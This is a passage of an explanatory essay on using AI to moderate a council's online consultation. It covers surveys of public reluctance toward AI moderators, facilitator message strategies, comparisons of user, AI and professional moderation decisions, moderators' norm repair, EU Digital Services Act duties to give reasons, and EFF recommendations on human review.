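| Expected quality of the discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Among 1,000 people like these, about 74 fewer would express an interest if an AI did the task. It is harder to say how many would stay away from a real discussion, because expressing an interest in a survey requires no commitment. The researchers also analysed the reasons given by 761 people who had said at least once that they had no interest. Distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45 percent, and another 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans.

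The reluctance varied with people's views of AI. On the seven-point scale for interest, the average penalty for AI was 0.30 points, and it grew by 0.13 for each extra point of worry about AI's risks to society. By a rough calculation, the penalty would be about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. There was little or no penalty among people who saw large benefits in AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who aren't.

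This could distort the council's consultation in a way the council couldn't detect by counting comments. Cameras would enforce the charge, and residents who distrust cameras may also distrust AI. If they stayed away from an AI-run page, the council would hear less opposition to the charge than there is.

The survey can't show whether people would rather have an AI moderate tone or reasoning, because some of its tasks combined the two. The "tone and authenticity" task, for example, included both analysing sentiment and mapping viewpoints. People were especially hesitant about AI that summarised, highlighted or organised arguments. A program that lists each side's unanswered arguments would do this kind of work. By contrast, people rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

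People who have taken part in an AI-supported discussion are more positive. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which participants on Stanford's automated platform rated their discussions as highly as participants in human-moderated ones did, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. People who used the Habermas Machine mostly felt that they had influenced the result, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Vuk and colleagues found that labelling ArgumentBot as an AI made no significant difference to its effects. People questioned by a Socratic program felt as much in control as others did.

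But everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, so the ratings exclude anyone put off by the mention of AI. Stanford's platform is also an easy case, because Gelauff and colleagues designed it to work without a "moderator persona". People who are happy for software to manage a queue may still object when it comments on their manners.

The council could measure this reluctance directly when it writes to households. Half of the letters would invite people to a page moderated by an AI and half to a page moderated by a council officer, and both descriptions would be accurate. The difference in how many people opened the page and posted would show how much AI moderation reduced participation.

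### The same message from a human and an AI

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project description that lists Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, reports an experiment on what people think of a facilitator's messages. The researchers used language models, which the description doesn't name, to write heated conversations between two people. One was about whether companies or consumers should take responsibility for the environment. A facilitator then posted a message using one of ten strategies. Some participants were told the facilitator was an AI and others that it was human, but the messages were worded identically.

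Participants rated the AI lower on both warmth and competence. The lower competence rating is more surprising, because people often think of machines as cold but capable. The researchers suggest that people doubt an AI's social judgement when emotions are high.

Participants also preferred messages that validated people's emotions, tried to bring the two sides together, or encouraged each side to take the other's perspective. They gave the worst ratings to messages about what other people do or what the community expects.

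A facilitator could use most of these strategies to intervene on either tone or reasoning. The table gives invented examples from the town's debate.

| Strategy | Used on tone | Used on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "It makes sense to be angry about this." | "The early shift is a real problem, and you were right to raise it." |
| Perspective-taking | "How might a councillor feel when reading this?" | "Why might a parent at the school want the charge?" |
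| Reminder of what others do | "Most people here keep it polite." | "Most people here say why they object." |

The ratings are therefore better evidence about how moderators should speak to people than about what they should intervene on. People may have rated reminders poorly because a reminder implies that the writer has fallen short, whereas validation starts from something she said. This needn't conflict with the r/science experiment, in which posting the rules brought in more newcomers. Everyone in a discussion saw those rules, so nobody had to read them as a reply to her own comment.

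The participants were onlookers judging invented quarrels, so their ratings don't show that any strategy improves a conversation. A bystander may admire a soothing message that the two people arguing would ignore or resent. The project description gives no sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell how much the choice of strategy matters compared with the label. If it matters much more, a well-chosen message from an AI could get better ratings than a badly chosen one from a human.

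Participants who had seen the AI facilitator were substantially less averse to it than those who hadn't. This suggests that some of the reluctance Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found might fade with experience, although these participants had only read an AI's message to somebody else.

Onlookers don't always like gentle replies. *Echoes of Norms (2026)* examined how bystanders reacted to Civilbot, a chatbot that answers hate speech. In an exploratory comparison of eight kinds of reply, questions that appealed to emotion in a positive tone scored lower than most of the others on quality, credibility and importance. Participants often found them idealised and emotionally hollow. Answering hatred is a different task from validating two people who are arguing about the environment, and the council's program might need a different manner for each. A gentle question to the resident who wants tenants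 on benefits to stay out of the consultation could look like a failure to object.

A second study by the facilitation researchers, still under way in June 2026, should provide better evidence. It pairs people who disagree and has them talk by text while an AI decides whether to step in. The AI can intervene when someone is dismissive or frustrated, makes an unsupported claim, or offers a counterargument, or when both people keep restating their views without engaging with each other's. It must then wait for at least eight messages from the participants before intervening again. A second AI invites the quieter person to speak if the other is dominating.

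The AI responds to both hostility and weak reasoning, so the researchers could check whether the same strategy works better after one than the other. They could also check whether stepping in after a counterargument does harm. On the council's page, a facilitator that did this would step in just as an opponent finally answered the point about the school.

### Whose standard of rudeness?

People may also judge a moderator by whether its decisions match their own. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared three sets of decisions about the same ten comments from the news site AOL. The comments included personal attacks, hate speech, violent language, sexually explicit remarks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). OpenWeb, the company behind AOL's comment system, surveyed 863 registered users, who saw each comment without its thread and chose whether to keep or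 remove it.

Users left the comments up in 66 percent of their decisions. OpenWeb's AI system, which used Perspective API among other signals, had initially allowed seven of the ten comments, and the company's professional moderators had approved five. Users' decisions matched the AI's 64.7 percent of the time and the professionals' 54.3 percent.

That gap of about ten points overstates how similarly users and the AI judged individual comments, because two lenient judges will often agree even if they choose comments at random. Given how often each left comments up, users would have agreed with the AI 56.4 percent of the time by chance, and with the professionals 50.0 percent of the time. Leniency alone therefore accounts for about six of the ten points. The AI also had an easier job, because a human would check any comment it marked "publish", whereas the professionals' decisions were final.

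Users also did not know what the AI had decided. Their agreement with it is therefore evidence about their standards, but they might still have objected to an AI applying those standards to them.

The reasons they gave for leaving comments up are more useful to the council.

| Reason | Share of decisions to leave a comment up |
|---|---|
| The comment isn't toxic | 38.2% |
| It is toxic, but not enough to justify removal | 34.8% |
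| Free speech | 7.8% |
| It is only an opinion | 2.1% |
| The context is missing | 1.5% |
| Other remedies are better, such as downvoting or ignoring it | 0.6% |

In more than a third of these decisions, people recognised a problem but still didn't want the comment removed. Those decisions make up about 40 percent of the total when combined with all the decisions to remove a comment. A council that asked residents only whether comments were rude would overestimate support for deleting them. The survey offered no middle option, so it can't show how many users would have preferred a warning, a rewording or a question.

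Users left up personal attacks 70 percent of the time and hate speech 54 percent of the time, which fits the distinction between incivility and intolerance. But each category had only two comments, so the result depends heavily on the choice of examples. Users left up one personal attack 83 percent of the time and the other 56 percent.

The 84 percent figure for doxxing is a reason not to simply adopt users' standards. Users can tolerate a comment that exposes one person's private details because that person bears the harm. The people who volunteered for an unpaid survey may also be more tolerant of rough comments than people who avoid the site.

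### A chance to put it right

All of these decisions concerned a single comment, but human moderators often care more about what happens next. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. The moderators broadly shared deliberative theorists' standards of civility and rationality, but departed from equality because they gave priority to excluding people who acted in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refused to repair their breaches of the rules.

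On this account, breaches are routine, and a discussion stays healthy if people correct them after a warning or a temporary ban. A resident who removes "you clowns" when asked has corrected the breach. If the resident instead posts it again after three warnings, the moderator can see a refusal that wasn't evident from the first comment. Mill thought observers could rarely establish bad faith in argument, but repeated refusal is at least easier to observe than a motive.

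The idea works less well for reasoning. A resident who ignores the question "What would the charge change for you?" hasn't refused to repair anything, because leaving out a reason broke no rule. If the program counted unanswered questions towards a ban, answering them would no longer be optional, even if the page said it was.

Counting warnings can also multiply a classifier's bias. The invented driver's dialect gives each of his harmless comments a 40 percent chance of a wrongful sanction, compared with 10 percent for other residents. If the errors are independent, the chance that three harmless comments in a row all draw a warning is 6.4 percent for him and 0.1 percent for the others. The fourfold bias becomes 64-fold, and the driver would look like someone who refuses to learn. A human should therefore read the comments before the program bans anyone.

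The interviews are evidence of what moderators value, and the people they exclude might describe the same events differently. The moderators also rely on warnings, even though reminders of what a community expects were rated poorly. Reminders may work even when onlookers dislike them, or warnings may work only because they carry the threat of a sanction.

### Explanations and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets legal duties for sites that restrict what users post. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes, hides or demotes something because it is illegal or breaks the site's terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, provided it has her contact details. The statement has to cover:

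- what the restriction is and how long it lasts;
- the facts behind the decision, and whether the site used automated means to find the content or decide on it;
- the law or rule involved, and why the content breaches it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Online platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small firms are generally exempt from these further duties.

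A toxicity score alone would fall well short of this standard. A notice would come much closer if it read "We removed your comment because 'you clowns' insults the councillors, which rule 4 forbids" and also mentioned the program's role and the right to complain.

The duty to give reasons depends on whether the site restricts a comment, not on whether the problem is tone or reasoning. The wording of Article 17 suggests the following for the council's options.

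| What the program does | Does it have to give a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a comment because it breaks a rule against insults or a rule requiring reasons | Yes |
| Hides or demotes a comment because it breaks either rule | Yes |
| Asks the writer to reconsider, but lets her post anyway | No |
| Offers a rewording that she can refuse | No |
| Asks an optional question under a published comment | No |
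| Rejects a comment until she fills in the "because" field | Unclear |

An optional question leaves the comment as visible as before, so the site has no restriction to explain. The compulsory field is harder to classify. A court might accept the site's argument that it never received a comment to restrict, or the writer's argument that her comment is missing because it didn't meet the site's rules.

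Article 17 doesn't cover gentler interventions. A resident who gets a pointless question under every comment has no right under it to learn why, even if the questions eventually drive her away. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems that talk directly to people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't give her a way to contest the questions. A council that wants to meet the test of explanation and challenge would have to go further than the law by giving a reason for each question and a button to stop the questions.

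The Digital Services Act may not bind the council, because it covers services offered to people in the EU and the town charges in pounds. Even in Dublin, a free consultation page might fall outside the Act, which concerns services normally provided for payment. Its preamble also says that a newspaper's comment section may be too minor a feature to make the site an online platform. But a public authority that restricts residents' speech has at least as much reason to explain itself as a social media company does.

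Campaigners want more human involvement than the Act requires. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation. In 2020 the EFF argued that platforms' greater use of automation during the pandemic should be temporary. It now accepts that automation is permanent and asks under what conditions platforms should use it.

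EFF published eight recommendations in July 2026. It argues that automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them, and that companies should disclose when they use such tools and audit them for bias, especially in less widely spoken languages. It also says that users should be able to appeal and supply missing context, and that a human should decide the appeal. EFF opposes laws that would in effect force platforms to automate moderation. It endorses the Santa Clara Principles, civil society standards that would allow automatic removal only where a company is highly confident that its process is accurate.

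Besides being cheap, automated moderation can spare human moderators from disturbing material that damages their mental health, as EFF acknowledges. EFF also quotes a 2025 joint declaration in which free-expression representatives of the UN and three regional organisations warn that AI moderation can lead to excessive removal, discrimination and censorship.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, made similar demands in January 2021. Instagram's automated system had removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. The board told the company to inform users when automation had acted against their content, and to let them appeal to a human when it had removed their content for nudity.

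It is hard to have humans review appeals when there are millions of removals a day, but the council would have far fewer. If the invented classifier deleted comments at a threshold of 0.9 and every commenter affected appealed, an officer would have only 50 comments to read, each in its thread.
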